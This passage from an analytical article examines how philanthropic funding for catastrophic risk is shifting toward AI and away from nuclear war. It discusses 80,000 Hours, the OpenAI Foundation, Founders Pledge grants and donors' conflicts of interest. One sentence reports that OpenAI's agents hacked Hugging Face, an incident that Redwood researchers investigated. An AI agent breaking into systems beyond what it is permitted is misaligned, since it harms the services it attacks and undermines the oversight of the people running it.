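Researchers who study catastrophic risk also neglect nuclear war. In a 2025 bibliometric review, Florian Jehn and colleagues analysed more than 3,000 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk, and grouped them by the works they cite. AI, climate change and pandemics each had a recognisable body of research, while nuclear war received little attention. This is partly because scholars who write about nuclear war, as some have since 1945, publish mostly in security studies journals, and many would never call it a "global catastrophic risk". The review is better evidence that catastrophic risk researchers and security scholars rarely read each other's work than that nobody studies nuclear war. That separation could still affect funding,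 since a donor who learns about catastrophe from the newer field will hear little about arms control.

### 80,000 Hours changes its advice

The careers charity 80,000 Hours influences where people work more than where money goes. In 2025 it announced it would focus its new work on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It kept its existing articles on pandemics, nuclear war and other problems online, but stopped treating those problems as equal candidates for new work. Its staff thought AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, that the risks were large and that few people were working on them.

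AI had topped the charity's list of problems for years, so the order hadn't changed. But its staff had come to think that the gap between first and second place was wider and that time was short. They thought 2035 might be too late to start working on AI safety, although someone who enters biosecurity then may still do a great deal of good.

That is a sound reason for a small organisation to specialise, as long as the timelines are right. If AGI takes until 2050, the charity will have spent some years steering people away from fields that needed them. This would hurt nuclear policy most, because it has lost its largest funder and few other organisations recruit for it. Biosecurity is better protected because Coefficient is hiring for it and funding it anyway.

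### The OpenAI Foundation and the merging of categories

The OpenAI Foundation's commitment of at least $1 billion covers more than AI safety. Taylor divides it between curing diseases, jobs and the economy, community programmes and "AI resilience", without saying how much each will get. The money is an early instalment on a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. According to Fortune (2026), the harms the Foundation hopes to reduce are those to jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's.

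The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience work has three parts: the effects of AI on children and young people, the safety of AI models, and biosecurity. The biosecurity part covers both natural outbreaks and those caused with AI's help. A grant to detect a new influenza strain will therefore count as AI money at the OpenAI Foundation and as pandemic money at Coefficient. Combined totals by hazard for the two funders will be wrong unless someone checks each grant.

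The Founders Pledge fund made only ten grants in 2025, so they are easy to sort by main subject. Nuclear risk received $690,000, AI $540,000, AI and biology together $350,000, and teaching arms control negotiators about AI $100,000. Grants involving AI made up 59 per cent of the money, and grants involving nuclear weapons or arms control made up 47 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the $100,000 grant counts towards both.

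Merging the categories makes practical sense, since the arms control course, for example, may prepare diplomats for treaties on either technology. It also lets a funder support older causes under a fashionable name. But it makes it harder to ask whether AI or pandemics should come first, and outsiders can no longer check whether a funder's spending matches its stated view of the risks.

### Money from the AI companies

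Much of the new money comes from people who have grown rich from AI. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and its employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars. The running total of AI grants on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to produce a surge of philanthropy and is preparing for much larger growth in 2027 and 2028.

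These donors often understand the technology and took its dangers seriously before most people did. They also have a conflict of interest. If most of a donor's wealth is in an AI company's shares, halting AI development would cost the donor a fortune, while research into making the company's models safer might raise the share price. These donors may sincerely prefer the research, but a field that depends on them could end up with many engineers and few people arguing for a halt, even if nobody has rejected that argument on its merits.

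The OpenAI Foundation has the clearest conflict of interest. Its wealth is largely in OpenAI shares, and Taylor chairs both its board and the company's. Its resilience programme, which is run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, will pay for independent testing of AI models. A tester who finds a serious fault in an OpenAI product would be reporting on the company whose shares fund the tester's next grant.

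Coefficient's position is less direct. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined the company in 2025. Redwood's chief scientist recently helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. There is no sign that Redwood's funding affected the findings, but OpenAI could point out that the money came from an investor in its rival.

A financial stake doesn't determine what a donor supports. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, yet his priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, off-switches and certification of data centres. Donors who want others to trust their grants can sell their shares early, or pass the money to a fund whose managers own none. At the least, testers of a company's models shouldn't get most of their income from its owners.

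### Concentrating on AI or spreading the money

Someone with $10,000 to give should put it all wherever the next dollar does the most good, because the sum is too small to use up the best opportunities in any field. A funder with $1 billion, however, will exhaust the best AI projects and should then move to the next hazard. Coefficient describes its aim as equalising the value of the last dollar across its causes.

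How much nuclear work this would justify depends on which estimates the funder believes. If returns are logarithmic and the hazards are equally tractable, the best split is proportional to the risks. The table shows how much private money nuclear work should receive for every $1 billion for AI safety.

| Source of the estimates | Outcome | Nuclear money per $1bn for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe in the next century | $10m |
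| Specialists in the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | about $180m |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | about $190m |
| Specialists in the 2022 tournament | Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | about $670m |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | about $1.9bn |

Private donors spend perhaps $30 million to $50 million a year on nuclear risk, which is already more than Ord's figures would justify and far less than any of the other estimates would. A funder who trusts Ord and cares most about existential catastrophe can therefore easily defend concentrating on AI. A funder who relied on the tournament would need some further reason to do so.

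Governments already spend billions on nuclear risk, more than any figure in the table. Nuclear work needs no private money if that spending does the same job as a foundation's, but Toma thinks it does a different one. Governments pursue their own national security, and she argues that somebody outside them has to question their policies and sustain ideas that no ministry will fund. One example is unofficial talks between American, Russian and Chinese experts, which are valuable partly because no government runs them.

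Another argument for concentrating funding on AI safety is that the money may have a deadline, unlike money for nuclear risk. If AI goes well, it might also help with the other hazards, while progress on arms control would do little to make an AI system safe.

Founders Pledge argues the opposite in its report, saying that an "all-hazards approach" catches opportunities "falling between the cracks" of funds devoted to one risk. Its fund's largest grant in 2025, $400,000, went to research on how to end a nuclear war once it has started, which gets far less attention than preventing one. A fund that gave only to AI would not have considered this research. But Founders Pledge's fund received $8.25 million in 2025 and spent only $1.68 million, so finding good projects across several fields is evidently slow.

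Preserving expertise is another reason to spread money across hazards. A nuclear specialist who leaves for another career at 35 probably won't return when a crisis comes, and training a replacement takes many years. Continuing to fund a small field protects against having ranked the hazards wrongly. This protection matters more when a few large funders share the same staff, reading and forecasts, because they are likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

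A grant of $10 million a year would be about 1 per cent of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026, and nearly twice what the nuclear consortium distributed in its first round. Coefficient is short of staff, not money, so the main constraint would be the time of someone who knows the field, and the consortium already employs such people.
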